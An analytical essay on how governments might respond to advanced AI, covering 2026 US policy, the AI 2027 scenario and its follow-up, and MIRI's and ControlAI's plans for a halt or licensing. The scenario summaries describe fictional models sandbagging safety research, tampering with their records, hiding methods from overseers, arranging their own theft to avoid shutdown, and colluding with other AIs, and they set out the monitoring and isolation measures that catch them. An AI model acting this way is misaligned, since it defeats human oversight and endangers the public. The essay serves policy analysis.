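After Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed officials with its hacking ability in April, the administration also began to influence when companies release their models. An executive order of June 2 invites developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new system before they share it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as stopping short of formal licensing. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's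 request, then released it in July once officials approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to much of the administration's policy, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. If so, visible capability has led Washington towards the licensing that Aschenbrenner dismissed. Officials can delay a product, but the company still owns the model, employs the researchers and decides what to train next.

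The government has so far asked for cooperation in countering espionage. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies to protect data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information and joint testing. These measures fall well short of the controls on researchers that Aschenbrenner expected. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

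State ownership has come up for quite different reasons. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in shares, so that the public would own part of them. Days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), people in the industry had talked of stakes of 1% to 5%, and some hoped sharing the wealth would make AI less unpopular. OpenAI then proposed giving the government 5% of itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby mentions other possible motives, including friendship with the President and government contracts.

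Such a purchase would no longer be unusual. The government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump has also raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) regards these holdings as bids for control, because the companies did not need rescuing. A 5% share of OpenAI would give the government some influence and a share of any profits, but it would not put officials in charge of the research or move anyone to a secure site. Outright seizure has advocates, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman. His case for it in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) comes from the left and rests on taking a dangerous technology away from its wealthy owners, not on beating China to superintelligence.

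## AI 2027: official alarm, then a leaked memo

Officials in *AI 2027* also come to recognize what AI can do, in stages between February and August 2027. But unlike the officials Aschenbrenner expects, they respond at each stage by tightening security and helping the leading company go faster. They don't demand a say in how the company uses its AI until October, after a newspaper reports on a leaked memo.

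### From the first briefing to the intelligence explosion

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to survive and copy itself on outside computers if it escaped. The company decides not to release the model, so hardly anyone outside learns of the danger except a few dozen officials and the Chinese spies on its staff. In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI Safety Institute. Its leaders reason that only the executive branch could stop them now, and that officials would be displeased to learn about the model some other way.

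The officials are most interested in hacking. Each copy of Agent-2 is slightly worse at it than the best humans, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and a staff member sets out options up to full nationalization. The President takes the industry's advice to leave the company alone and asks only for better security.

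The new requirements come too late to stop Chinese agents from stealing Agent-2. OpenBrain notices the theft and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, but they do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The theft brings in officials only to guard the model, even though it ought to strengthen the case for nationalization. It also gives everyone a reason to hurry, because DeepCent can now use Agent-2 in its own research.

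By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what it will mean. They again respond by tightening security, this time requiring clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their jobs, as do some who sympathize with the AI safety movement, because they might become whistleblowers. The government's response to Agent-3 therefore makes a later disclosure less likely.

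In July, OpenBrain publicly announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside testers find that someone who retrained the model could get frighteningly good help with biological weapons. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. In polls, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. Rival companies call for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but the President supports OpenBrain and their calls fail.

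In August the White House grasps that AI now does most of the work of improving AI. OpenBrain's systems make its research about 25 times as fast as people could alone, and DeepCent's make theirs about 10 times as fast. The mood among the officials who know this is as grim as it was in the worst part of the Cold War. They restrict chip exports further, offer the public job training and unemployment insurance, and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy.

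They also make contingency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres if the country's lead were in danger. Another is for military strikes on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and diplomats sketch a treaty under which both countries might halt research. The President wonders whether the AIs are on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient.

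By the end of August, the government has considered both nationalization and a halt and has adopted neither. This fits Kingdon's model, since the solutions exist but nobody has yet had a pressing reason to use them. Officials are alarmed, but mostly about China, and their fear of losing the race makes them reluctant to slow their own country's AI development.

### The memo and the backlash

In September, OpenBrain's staff begin to suspect Agent-4, the model that now does most of the company's research. Agent-3, which tests it, adds random noise to some copies. Noise should make a model worse at everything, but these copies get better at some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing that work badly and the noise had interfered. Probes inside the model also detect patterns associated with deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks.

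Neither finding is proof, because the probes give false alarms and odd results are common in AI research. Agent-4 has hurt nobody and has not tried to escape, since it can gain more by appearing trustworthy. The safety researchers write a memo asking the company to suspend Agent-4 until they understand it. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and Agent-4 keeps working.

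In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The article reports the model's misalignment and its ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and automate most white-collar jobs. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition, call stopping AI their top priority, some because of job losses and others because of misalignment. America's allies learn they have been shown only obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

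The White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when OpenBrain's employees protest.

The galvanizing incident is the leak itself, since the evidence against Agent-4 has not changed since September. The moment favours a backlash because AI now does a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024, and ten thousand people marched against it in Washington a year earlier. The story therefore fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding about accumulated experience, even though the final trigger comes on a single day.

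The leak is close to necessary for any oversight that could still make a difference. Without it, nothing would prompt the subpoenas and the summits. The Oversight Committee might still form, because officials are already nervous about the pace of progress and have begun to fear OpenBrain's power as a private company. They would probably demand a share of control eventually. But in November OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, a far more capable successor secretly loyal to Agent-4, so a committee that first met in the new year would be taking advice from the system it was supposed to oversee. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland put the story's point of no return in late 2027.

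The leak also depends on someone first catching Agent-4. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch it, because the model is already somewhat superhuman at coding and AI research, and they do not know how hard a real company would look. Without that detection, there would be no memo, and a whistleblower would have much less to disclose.

### One leak and two votes

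The worried researchers want the new committee to stop all use of Agent-4, because years of progress are happening in weeks and the whole project relies on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4, which would let the work continue at almost full speed. The scenario's two endings diverge here.

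| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Agent-4 | Designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests | Loses its shared memory, and OpenBrain later shuts it down |
| Talks with China in late 2027 | President turns down a pause | Diplomats discuss several options and agree on none |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
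| American–Chinese deal | 2029, a sham arranged by two misaligned AIs | July 2028, arranged by one aligned and one misaligned AI |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone | People prosper, while a tiny group controls the AIs |

AI 2027 has two endings, which differ by two of the ten votes on the oversight committee. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts because of public pressure and its own fear of misalignment. In the race ending, its members have seen the same press coverage but accept a few quick fixes, including some retraining, and the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-5 then keeps the committee from seeing evidence that would make it stop. The public is still alarmed after the vote, and most Americans favour talks when a frightened Chinese leadership offers large concessions for a pause, but the President decides there is no reason to stop while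 the US is winning.

In the slowdown ending, the leaked memo's evidence is too weak to convince OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down, but it prompts them to investigate. The committee first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 have been exchanging information, so the copies have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can monitor. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside experts, who isolate older copies and question each one about the same research. Unable to coordinate their answers, the copies contradict one another. The experts conclude that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read the internal workings of neural networks and has hidden the method so that it can control its successor. This discovery convinces the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

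OpenBrain then slows down but does not halt. It builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The company loses its lead over DeepCent as a result, and the President compensates by getting it more computing power. He uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five nearest American competitors and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The competitors' leaders could fight this in court, but they cooperate in return for places in the combined project.

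Superintelligence arrives four months later than in the race ending. In those months the researchers learn to build a model whose goals they can check, so the delay may well save humanity. But the government that slowed down in October decides in February 2028 to try to beat China outright. Its main lasting reform is a form of nationalization. Officials had drawn up the legal plan for it in August, before the leak, because they feared China. Congress also approves a few payments to workers who have lost their jobs.

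A leak in *AI 2027* is thus nearly necessary for oversight but not sufficient for restraint. That conclusion deserves limited weight, because the two votes don't come from a model of how committees behave. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible continuation, then went back to the same point and wrote a more hopeful one. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to identify the decisions that separate success from failure, and that a single ending might have made them look too confident. The two endings show that they think a leak could lead to either vote, but not how likely each vote is.

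### How lucky the slowdown has to be

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, admires the forecast but finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Writing only for himself in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he expects many serious people to dismiss the *New York Times* article as exaggerated. OpenBrain's press office would contradict it, other news would compete with it, and politicians would keep insisting that America must beat China. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would worry much about misalignment. Leaders who have spent their lives managing people would probably ask for better supervision of the AI, when they might need a different kind of AI.

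Harms adds that if 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, the great majority still do not take it seriously. This is unfair to the scenario, because respondents are choosing among all the country's problems. In the slowdown ending, 20% puts AI at the top of the list for the first time, and a president would notice that. The point about leaders is stronger, because the public in the story is divided. Some people want AI shut down, others want to race faster, and activists talk about a basic income, so the government can satisfy many of its critics by forming a committee.

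The objection also applies to the slow awakening earlier in the year. Harms is wary of stories in which a country "wakes up", because most people change their views gradually. The release of ChatGPT did change minds suddenly, but most of those people came to believe only that AI was probably important. Harms expects several models to try to escape or to lie to their operators by the summer of 2027, and expects only safety researchers to care. After enough ambiguous alarms, people in power would learn to ignore them. This habituation could make the memo much less effective.

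Nationalization could more easily happen without the leak. In the scenario Harms finds most plausible, reports that China has taken the lead push the White House to force the American laboratories to work together. Fear of a rival's capability would then be enough to produce the government project, much as Aschenbrenner expects, and the public might play little part.

Lifland largely accepts that the good ending needs luck. He told AXRP that its characters could not be confident of success, because they had only a few extra months in the middle of an uncomfortably fast intelligence explosion. Lifland and his co-authors tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because governments would have had to cooperate too well. So even with a leak, a furious public and summits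 demanding a pause, they could not write a long pause that they found believable. This is evidence of what a few well-informed people thought plausible in 2024 and early 2025.

The slowdown ending also depends on several lucky events in a row. Suppose that the detection, the leak and the vote each had an even chance, given the step before. The slowdown would then happen one time in eight, and the researchers would still have to build a safe model within months. These odds are invented, but even with a 70% chance at each step, the slowdown would happen only about a third of the time, which is too unlikely to rely on. Axios reports that a later proposal from the AI 2027 team would spread power among more companies and countries, whereas the slowdown ending concentrates it.

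### Whether Agent-4 would accept its shutdown

Another objection is that Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity by October, could prepare a way out before the committee meets. It could let a rival steal a copy of it, or give better advice to the members who want to race and publicize embarrassing facts about those who don't. Harms thinks it would have read *AI 2027* and know that a misalignment scandal might end in its shutdown. If so, it would escape as a precaution, then campaign to be recognized as a person while friendly countries gave it a home.

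AI 2027 considers this objection but leaves the story unchanged, offering three replies. Agent-4 may be brilliant at AI research but much less able at office politics. The committee might lock the shared memory without warning, leaving Agent-4 no time to react. And if Agent-4 did win the vote by persuasion, the result would be the scenario's race ending. The second reply is weak, since engineers would have to plan and test the lock on a network that Agent-4 is guarding. The third concedes a lot, because it means that the more politically capable Agent-4 is, the less likely the slowdown becomes.

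Lifland's case for not escaping is better. The leading companies own most of the world's advanced chips, so an AI that escaped would have far less computing power than the AIs still inside. Each copy it made would increase the chance of discovery, and discovery would unite people against it. If it stayed inside OpenBrain, it could expect to take over the company's decisions within months and then become an adviser to the government. But this argument applies to an AI that people still trust. Lifland acknowledges that escape becomes more attractive to an AI that cannot hope to shape its successor. A model under investigation after a leak might well be in that position.

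The AI 2027 team also cites its roughly 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the moves of the main parties. No AI in these exercises prepared its escape in the ways the critics describe, though the team adds that this may only show a lack of imagination among the players. Such games are good for uncovering moves that an author working alone would miss, but they are much weaker evidence about probabilities, because the people playing Agent-4 are trying to imagine something cleverer than themselves. Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the games had ended. A count of how often a leak occurred, and how often the players then slowed down, would be more useful here than the number of games.

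### The 2026 follow-up

The AI Futures Project returned to the problem in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario that Steven Veld wrote while training with the team as a safety researcher. It changes two main assumptions. Agent-4 fights back, and OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind. Lifland told AXRP that the original had a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024. By publication, he said, the team could see the race tightening but would have had to rewrite too much to reflect it.

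The follow-up includes a fatal incident. In early summer 2027, a hospital network has NeuroMorph's AI update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the AI removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The AI's records show that it knew of the risk and did not tell the engineers. Protests break out in several states, and NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires companies to submit their leading models to the Department of Energy for security tests and provides $1.5 billion for safety research.

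These deaths break a deadlock over an existing policy, roughly as Birkland would predict, but they do not slow the race. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain keeps increasing its lead. In these two scenarios, the government does more in response to a memo about a model that has hurt nobody than in response to four deaths, perhaps because a faulty hospital system looks like a product its maker can repair.

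The memo about Agent-4 leaks in October here too, and this time the President orders restraint. He has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its own records beforehand, and the results leave human experts uncertain, but the White House decides that it cannot run an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned. The order comes too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers take a copy of it. It did so in the days before the leak, when OpenBrain's researchers circulated their memo inside the company and Agent-4 realized that it might be shut down.

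Agent-4 spreads from China to other countries and offers its services to their governments, and more than a dozen accept. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America continues. The AIs on the two sides then negotiate a settlement. Its public part is an arms-control treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months and bans AI research until the end of 2028. The settlement also secretly gives the two misaligned AIs three-quarters of the resources of space. This is the only real halt in either scenario. Governments accept it under threat of war and on the advice of the AIs it is supposed to control.

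## MIRI: seeking an international halt without waiting for a disaster

MIRI wants governments to agree to a halt before anything has gone badly wrong. It hopes to achieve this by convincing enough people in Washington and Beijing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The halt in the *AI 2027* follow-up comes much later, on the brink of nuclear war and on the advice of AIs that are already misaligned.

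### What governments would sign

The United States and China have to sign first, because most of the leading developers work there. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that would govern the agreement, and each would keep using its own intelligence services to check on the other. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, some in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, others under the threat of sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

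The agreement would require approval for new training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of models that existed before the agreement, since companies could otherwise keep improving their strongest systems. People could still use those systems, and officials could make exceptions for things like medical software and self-driving cars.

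To win approval, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data and use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues like the research ban less than any other part of the plan, but they think the limits on computation would fail without it. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds every year. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it roughly sevenfold.

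Governments could police research because the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, few enough to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. States would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then set out to build superintelligence, it would face the same sabotage or military strikes as a country that had never joined.

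The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and largely agree on which methods work.

### Saying it without compromise

MIRI used to work mainly on technical AI alignment, but by 2024 it had put policy and communications first. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* describes the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

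MIRI fears that legislators, who usually get things done by compromise, would weaken a strong bill until it was useless. It therefore wants them to understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI writes that they will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if they come to understand this central truth." Taken literally, this means that a disaster would matter only if it helped legislators understand, and that they would act without one if they already understood.

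Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It declined, partly because many other organizations already take that approach and partly because it doubts a softened message could justify the drastic measures it seeks. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, particularly those with national security experience. It also wants to reach the general public, because elected officials like to please voters, and technical experts, who can hold its arguments to a high standard.

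MIRI does not organize protests, and in 2024 it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, although it supports people who do. It argues that by the time anyone could demonstrate the capabilities that worry it most, it would be too late. So it has chosen not to produce the kind of event that Aschenbrenner expects to make Washington take AI seriously. MIRI also asks for an "off-switch" that would let governments halt AI later, a smaller request that it hopes will win support sooner than a ban.

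The strategy called for a short, powerful book for general readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone will die.

### Results so far

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, endorsed it, as did Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan remained sceptical that AI would cause extinction but thought the argument deserved a hearing. He is the sort of adviser MIRI wanted to reach, and his response shows that someone can take the argument seriously without supporting a halt.

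MIRI reported in its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), that a clip from Soares's Harvard talk had gone viral on TikTok, and that a survey before and after the talk suggested it had made an impression on the audience. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, had appeared on Fox News to connect Claude Mythos with the wider danger from advanced AI. This is evidence that MIRI can get attention, and perhaps that its case persuades people who will listen to it for an hour. However, people who attend a book talk have already shown an interest, and senators rarely have an hour to listen.

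Broader support for a ban has also grown. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute organized the statement, so it is better evidence of the movement's strength than of MIRI's.

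The clearest political result was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Days later, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain had a bill with the same aim.

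The American bill comes close to MIRI's full demand. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

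*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MIRI's draft similarly defines it by the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. But the bill is broader, because it also covers AI that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Casar added that it would ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, that might cover models that companies already sell.

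Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a natural ally, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

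It is hard to tell how much of this is MIRI's doing. Readers of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* pressed for concrete reasons to donate to MIRI rather than to other organizations, and the events of 2026 have made its contribution harder to isolate. Other groups were campaigning for similar laws, while new models and accidents were frightening people who had never heard of MIRI. In a post called *Meeting the moment*, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing a resignation from Anthropic, calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. At least some of those employees had probably been worried for years, so an event may have prompted them to speak up rather than changed their minds.

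### Why MIRI would not wait

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe" in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They advise against relying on a warning shot.

They expect most warnings to be unclear. People once assumed that the world would pay attention if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response has been "a collective shrug." A slightly more competent escape attempt next year would no longer be news, and the first successful one would come too late to serve as a warning.

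They argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy bid for power that people could stop at the last moment. Any disaster that humanity survives would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and AI companies could cite it as a reason to keep building AI. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, the companies might say they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

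Even people who wanted to learn from an AI accident might find it hard. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes to particular wires, coolant and cabin air, because they understood every component. When a model misbehaves, its developer can usually only retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares would still use an incident if one came. They think a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, much as September 11 gave an opportunity to American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government. But people in governments around the world would have to be "already prepared and ready to go." They also think the change might begin without a disaster, if a new algorithm made AI systems take the initiative in ways that alarm people, or if their book set off a chain of reactions.

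Waiting would also make the halt harder. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. The longer governments waited, the more chips inspectors would have to find, some of them perhaps in secret state facilities.

Algorithmic progress would make a halt harder to enforce the longer governments waited. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. If governments waited that long for a disaster and then signed the 2025 draft unchanged, a training run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no approval, could produce a model as capable as one trained in 2025 with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows. Governments could lower the limits, but then they would have to monitor far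 smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary people's computers.

### Removing the incident

Scher and colleagues sketch a route to the full agreement that contains no incident at all:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and notify each other before large training runs.
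3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it, carefully.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Arms control has often developed in a similar way, and the scenario's early steps require little of governments. But they don't explain why governments would move from annual reports to a ban on their own companies' main business. They say only that stronger steps can follow as political will grows, without saying what would make it grow.

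MIRI's answer is understanding, and events in 2026 provide a rough test of it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez propose a moratorium on AI data centres |
| April | Claude Mythos alarms officials with its hacking ability |
| May 11 | Sanders calls for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence |
| July | The public learns that OpenAI's agents reached the internet on their own |
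| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil the bill |

Sanders was asking for a treaty two months before the news about OpenAI's agents. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* mentions a meeting he held at the Capitol, where American and Chinese scientists warned him how unprepared the world was. MIRI believes in this kind of persuasion. Mythos had already appeared, so a capability milestone may have helped persuade him, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) shows that he was trying to block the industry's expansion before Mythos appeared.

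Sanders first supported a ban without a harmful incident, but later incidents probably helped turn his demand into a bill. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a response to several recent events. According to the release, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

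A halt needs many more people than that. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. President Trump would have to cooperate too. In September, the week of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi.

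China's position is less clear. In a memo updated in October, MIRI compiles Chinese statements going back to 2017 and finds a consistent willingness to engage on global AI governance. But a government can sincerely want to take part in global governance and also want its own companies to catch up, so the memo is better evidence that China would negotiate than that it would agree to a halt.

A halt could begin without an incident, because the first stage needs only two leaders, and a US president who had been persuaded could start without Congress. Americans might also elect a president who already supports a halt, but the next president takes office in January 2029. MIRI thinks that superintelligence could arrive before then, and that nobody can predict when the point of no return will come.

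MIRI's plan therefore depends more on an incident if time is short. If superintelligence is ten or fifteen years away, campaigners have several elections to build support, and an incident would only speed that up. If it could arrive before 2029, they have to change the minds of the people now in charge. Argument has not done that so far, so on a short timetable the plan almost certainly requires some kind of shock, though not necessarily a deadly one. A near miss that convinced a president that nobody could control the next model would suit MIRI better than a terrorist attack, because it would draw attention directly to superintelligence. The summer's incidents were of roughly the right kind, but they did not stop Trump from talking about AI as a race.

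### Can so costly a demand win without a shock?

Critics can accept all of MIRI's beliefs about superintelligence and still doubt that an argument would persuade governments to give up so much. Scher and colleagues cite many precedents for parts of their agreement, and some of these came without a disaster. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Twenty years later, governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before such weapons were common. But neither agreement required much sacrifice, because the biologists gave up only a small part of their research and armies had plenty of other weapons.

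The precedents in which states gave up more are less encouraging. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships, but they also saved the cost of a building race. Halting AI would destroy private investments and future profits. Nuclear arms control came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so no negotiator had to be persuaded that the bomb worked. A president who signed MIRI's agreement would have no comparable proof of AI's danger.

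MIRI's argument is also hard for an outsider to check. One critic of MIRI's strategy put the chance of doom below 20%, against the more than 80% he attributed to several people at MIRI, and complained that they rarely predict anything that could be tested before the catastrophe. Another reader answered that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A third agreed but pointed out that those scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070. The difficulty matters because MIRI's plan relies on understanding, and officials who cannot judge the theory for themselves will look for events that seem to confirm it, such as an AI incident.

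MIRI replies that a shock mostly helps people who were already worried. Washington's behaviour in 2026 fits this well. After the summer's incidents, Sanders, who already wanted a treaty, produced a bill, while Trump continued to treat AI as a race. The release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 seems to have had a similarly limited effect. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers, argues that the model briefly drew policymakers' attention but that they were still worried about the wrong risks.

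But this reply shows only that a shock is not enough, not that persuasion is enough without one. MIRI's own comparison with Iraq suggests it isn't, since the officials who wanted that war did not get it until after September 11. The better defence of MIRI's campaign is that its allies in government will need to have understood the danger before any incident, and that persuasion is the only means they have if none comes. These can be good reasons to campaign now even if the campaign will probably fail without a shock.

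There may also be more support for a halt than is visible. MIRI says that many people at more cautious organizations agree with it in private but say something weaker in public. A legislator who favours a halt but thinks it hopeless has little reason to mention it, and that silence makes a halt look hopeless to others. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Bourgon covered this problem, including the question of whether resignation is itself part of the danger. This support could surface quickly if enough people spoke up, and they would not need a disaster to prompt them. That would help MIRI most among people who already half agree, and nothing Trump has said suggests that he is one of them.

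## A Narrow Path: seeking licensing by persuading legislators

ControlAI tries to make legislators' private agreement public. Its staff meet legislators one at a time, explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. The plan behind the campaign, *A Narrow Path*, is less restrictive than MIRI's halt. Companies could keep training and selling AI under licence, as long as nobody built superintelligence or used methods likely to produce it suddenly.

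Miotti stressed this difference on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2024. He expected that, at current rates, AI would automate most labour even without superintelligence, and would transform work and education within five to ten years. A legislator who wants economic growth can accept that prospect more easily than a freeze. But an AI able to do most people's jobs would come close to surpassing humans at general tasks, which the plan forbids, so the regulator would have to stop companies just short of the most profitable product they could make.

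### Safety, Stability and Flourishing

Phase 0, Safety, consists of the national laws meant to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti and his co-authors picked a definite number so that they could test whether the measures together would hold that long. Miotti also thought governments would need most of that time to build new institutions and a new science. In 2024 he expected superintelligence in three to fifteen years, so the laws had to come quickly.

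Phase 1, Stability, would keep those laws from collapsing under international competition. A commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would monitor stocks of AI chips and check that member countries enforced the Phase 0 rules. Because each data centre's computing power would be limited, a country that wanted to train a forbidden model would have to smuggle in more chips and then wait years for the training to finish, which would give other countries time to notice.

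Members would also share a secure laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, for work too risky to leave to private companies. Its safe results would go to the countries that signed. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether a country like Nigeria could count on receiving them, since many advances would also have military uses. Miotti conceded that GUARD might have to release some results only to governments, which makes the offer less attractive to everyone else.

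Phase 2, Flourishing, depends on a science that does not yet exist. Nobody can calculate what a large model will be able to do before training it, the way engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before they build it. Miotti wants researchers to start by comparing AIs with people doing the same work, and eventually to develop a theory that predicts an AI's abilities. Countries could then build very powerful AI that remained a tool.

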